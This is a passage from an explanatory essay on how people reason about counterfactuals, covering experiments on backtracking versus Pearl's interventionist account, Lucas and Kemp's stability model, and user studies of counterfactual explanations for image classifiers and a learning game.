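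Of the students who read this puzzle, 80 per cent said that D would still have occurred and 79 per cent said that A would have. The rest of the 238 students read "if A then B" instead of "A causes B", and only 36 per cent of them said that A would still have been true. So people seem to assume that the earlier event still happened specifically when they think about causes. The percentages for the causal version also appear in Sloman and Lagnado's better-known 2005 article.

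They also told 78 students about a rocket ship in which component A causes component B to operate. When asked whether A would still operate if B were not operating, 68 per cent said yes. When asked whether A would still operate if something prevented B from operating, 89 per cent said yes.

Lance Rips reached a different result in 2010. He described machines in which components A and B made component C run, and asked people what would be true of A and B if C were not running. He varied whether A and B made C run always or only usually, whether C needed both of them, and how often A and B generally ran. *Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) reports that people's answers about A and B depended on all of these factors. Pearl's account cannot explain that, because an intervention on C never changes A or B. Rips also tested Hiddleston's rule of changing as little as possible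 in the background. According to the abstract of his article on PhilArchive, neither theory correctly predicted the backtracking answers in his first three experiments.

The conflict became sharper in 2013, when Rips and Brian Edwards asked people about devices with the same four-part structure as Sloman and Lagnado's puzzle. When the links were perfectly reliable and either B or C was enough for D, almost everyone said that A and D would not have operated if B had not. Most of Sloman and Lagnado's students had said the opposite.

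### Asking about the cause first

Gerstenberg and colleagues noticed that Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about D before A. Rips and Edwards let people choose the order, and most worked left to right across the diagram, starting with A.

They first repeated Rips and Edwards's experiment with 40 people, who each answered 72 questions about eight devices. The averages were very close to the earlier ones. For a reliable device in which D needed both B and C, 24 people backtracked and 8 answered as Pearl's account predicts.

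Then they gave 320 people one device each and controlled the order of the questions. These are the numbers of people whose answers to all three questions fitted each theory:

| Order of questions | Backtracking | Pearl's account | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then C, then D | 36 | 42 | 82 |
| D, then C, then A | 15 | 68 | 77 |

The order of the questions mattered most where the answer about D depends on whether one backtracks. When every component was running and either B or C was enough for D, people who answered about D first were more likely to say it would have operated. Their average was 0.5, compared with 0 for people who answered about A first, on a scale from −1 ("would not have operated") to 1 ("would have operated").

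About half of each group gave a set of answers that neither theory allows. Gerstenberg and colleagues think this is because people work through the device one part at a time. Someone who starts with D can see that C would keep it running without considering A. By the time they reach A, they have said that C ran and B did not, although A controls both. They can suppose that B had a fault or that C started by itself, and many answer "A might have operated". Le and Ganea likewise found that adults tend to use inconsistent strategies when a question requires them to reason backwards.

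Question order is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Students answered the rocket ship question about the cause first, and two thirds still said the cause would be unchanged. Among the people who started with A in the larger experiment, fewer than a quarter backtracked throughout. Gerstenberg and colleagues suspect that seeing many devices, some reliable and some not, encourages people to think about the whole system.

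### Wording and reliability

Rips and Edwards also asked some people what would have happened if component B "had not operated", and others what would have happened if it "had failed". People backtracked less with "failed", probably because the word suggests a fault in B itself, which is close to an intervention. "Had not operated" leaves open why B didn't operate.

People also backtracked less when the links were unreliable. If A always makes B run, B stopping proves that A has stopped too, but if A only usually makes B run, B could have stopped while A kept running. Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann (2007) found in *Effects of Fact Mutability in the Interpretation of Counterfactuals* that the strength of a causal link and its distance from the supposed event also affect which facts people change.

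The firing squad, where everyone always obeys, should therefore encourage backtracking more than the loan example does. Savings depend only loosely on income, so a reader can easily imagine an extra $3,000 without a new job. The word "prevented" made the intended reading clearer for the rocket ship, and a lender could probably do the same here by saying where the money came from.

### How much of the actual situation carries over?

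Lucas and Kemp (2015), in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, built a model that allows for both kinds of reasoning. It has a stability parameter, s, between 0 and 1. Each exogenous variable keeps its actual value with probability s. Otherwise, the model draws a new value according to how common each value is in general:

P(u\* | u) = s × [1 if u\* = u, otherwise 0] + (1 − s) × P(u\*)

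In their example, smoke from cooking bacon sets off an alarm. People cook bacon on 90 per cent of occasions, and air currents carry the smoke to the alarm on 90 per cent of occasions. Both happened this time. If s is 0.5, each would also have happened in the counterfactual world with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Would there still have been bacon if the alarm had been silent? If someone had disabled the alarm, its silence would not be evidence about the bacon, so the probability of bacon would still be 0.95. If we instead suppose that we had observed a silent alarm, then the bacon or the air currents must have been different. The probability of a silent alarm is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and the probability that there was bacon but the smoke missed the alarm is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The probability of bacon given a silent alarm is therefore 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49, so bacon is slightly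 less likely than not.

The formula matches Pearl's account when s is 1 and the supposition is an intervention, and the actual events make no difference when s is 0. It is also an example of what von Kügelgen and colleagues later called a backtracking conditional. With s at 0.5, the formula favours the actual values, but not symmetrically: a change from no bacon to bacon has a probability of 0.45, while the reverse change has a probability of only 0.05. This fits an older finding, cited by Lucas and Kemp, that people more readily imagine away exceptional events than routine ones.

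### Hormones in mice

Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments about hormones in mice, with the same participants in all six. Of the 111 who answered counterfactual questions, the researchers kept the 64 who made no mistakes on simple checks, such as whether hormone A would be present if hormone A were present.

The first experiment described two rare hormones that did not affect each other, and a mouse that had both. People judged how likely it was that the mouse would still have had hormone B if it had lacked hormone A. Pearl's account implies that it certainly would have. The average answer was 0.53 when the question supposed that someone had observed A to be absent, and 0.72 when it supposed that a special diet had prevented A. Both were higher than the answers from people who knew only that A was absent. People therefore gave some weight to the fact that the mouse actually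 had B, but much less than Pearl's account implies they should.

In the second experiment, hormone A caused B, which caused C, and the mouse had all three. People were more likely to think the mouse would still have A when a diet had prevented B than when they imagined observing that B was absent. This agrees with the rocket ship result.

The third experiment supports an assumption that Lucas and Kemp share with Pearl. In one group of questions, a link between two hormones occasionally worked in reverse for no stated reason. In another, a third hormone caused the reversal. People gave similar answers about the effect in both cases, with averages of 0.59 and 0.67. They seem to have treated the unexplained exception as caused by a hidden condition, like an exogenous variable, that could carry over to the counterfactual world.

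The fourth experiment is a problem for any theory that considers only the smallest possible change. Hormones A and B were each enough to produce C, and almost all mice had both, but the mouse in question had none of the three. If it had had C, either A or B alone would have been enough to explain it, but people thought each would probably have been present. They apparently considered worlds further from the actual one than necessary, because such worlds were more typical.

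Across all six experiments, the best value of s was 0.53. This is how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average answers:

| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Lucas and Kemp's model | 0.95 |
| Mixture of Pearl's account and ignoring the actual events | 0.83 |
| Rips's version of Hiddleston's rule | 0.70 |
| Ignoring the actual events | 0.66 |
| Pearl's account | 0.21 |

Pearl's figure is low partly because his account often gives a probability of 0 or 1, while people seldom express complete confidence. When Lucas and Kemp allowed for random guessing, Pearl's account did much better, but its errors were still more than twice as large as those of their own model. They chose s to fit these answers, but their model's errors hardly grew when they tested it on answers they had not used to set s. On Rips's data from 2010, their model did about as well as his, with correlations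 of 0.86 and 0.85, and needed one adjustable number instead of two.

The model wrongly predicts the same answer, about 0.58, to both questions in the first experiment, where people's average answers differed by 0.19. It also doesn't explain by itself why the order of questions matters. Lucas and Kemp suggest that people expect a question to be worth asking. If someone asks only whether A would have occurred without B, treating B's absence as an intervention would make the question pointless, so people look for a reading in which B's absence is informative. After a question about B's effects, people find it more natural to answer that A would have been unaffected.

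*Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduced another model, the Exogenous Sampler, and tested it on a realistic situation with both near and distant causes. The model performed as well as the leading ones and also specified the mental steps people might take to reach their answers, but no model was completely successful.

### From people's answers to a theory of causation

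These experiments matter to philosophers because Lewis and Pearl both appealed to ordinary judgments about counterfactuals. If most people readily revise an earlier event when they hear "had not operated", it is harder to claim that English speakers hold the past fixed by default. The results also count against Pearl's account as a complete description of how people think.

These findings do not show which account is right about causation. In the experiments with devices and hormones, the researchers told people what caused what, so the answers show how people use causal information they are given, not what makes it true that A causes B. Gerstenberg and colleagues changed people's answers about D by reordering the questions, which did not change how the device worked.

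There may also be no single right answer for a majority to give. Von Kügelgen and colleagues quote Woodward's view that the two kinds of counterfactual are "just different, with different truth conditions". On this view, someone who backtracks about the firing squad has answered a different question from Pearl's and has not necessarily made a mistake. But it matters a good deal to a lender which question its customers think the letter answers.

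### The counterfactuals people produce

Researchers have tested relatively few explanations of automated decisions on their intended users. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which only 36 of 127 papers on counterfactual explanations reported any evaluation by users, and about 7 per cent compared one method with another. The results the paper reviews are mixed. In one experiment, counterfactuals were better than causal explanations at helping people understand an app that gave advice on drink-driving. In another, explanations of why the system had not done something else were better than no explanation, but no better than other kinds.

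Delaney and colleagues asked people to produce explanations themselves. Participants saw handwritten digits and simple drawings that an image classifier had labelled wrongly, and edited each image to show how it would have had to look for the classifier to get it right. The researchers then compared these edits with the output of several algorithms, including the method of Wachter and colleagues. People made meaningful changes that were larger than the smallest edit that would work and brought the image closer to a typical example of the correct class.

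This is a good reason to doubt that people naturally have the nearest edit in mind, at least for images, where that edit can be almost invisible. It is weaker evidence about loans, where a small change to an income is easy to understand.

When people imagine how events could have gone better, they also tend to change things that someone could have controlled. *Imaginative Thought* describes an experiment about a friend who can win chocolates by doing a sum in her head within 30 seconds. She picks one of two envelopes, gets the harder sum and fails. People tended to say "if only she had chosen the other envelope", and seldom mentioned the time limit or the lack of pen and paper. A distance function does not prioritize controllable changes unless its designer builds that in.

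### Learning from the closest change

The counterfactuals people produce may not be the ones that help them most. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, studied this with a game in which 100 people ran a zoo for aliens. Players chose how much of each of five plants to feed the aliens, and a good diet made the group grow. They did not know that the second plant helped in proportion to its amount, but only when the amount of the fourth or fifth plant was also right. After every two feedings, the game showed them which diets would have worked better.

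One group saw the closest better diet, while the other saw a better diet from the data used to train the game's predictive model, which is one way to make an explanation plausible. Kuhl and colleagues expected the second group to learn more because its examples came from the data that contained the hidden rule, but the first group did better. In a survey afterwards, the two groups did not differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations.

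Kuhl and colleagues suggest that players may have found a diet close to their own more plausible, regardless of what the data contained. A simpler possibility is that a small change makes it easier to see which plant mattered, because fewer amounts differ from the player's last choice.

The game was also an unusually favourable setting for closest explanations. Every combination of plants was possible, so a closest diet could never be unrealistic, as a degree without the years of study would be. Players set each amount directly, and changing one plant did not change the others, so an input edit and an intervention always led to the same diet. The experiment therefore could not show whether a loan applicant would learn more from "income of 100 and savings of 25" or from "income of 85 and savings of 28".
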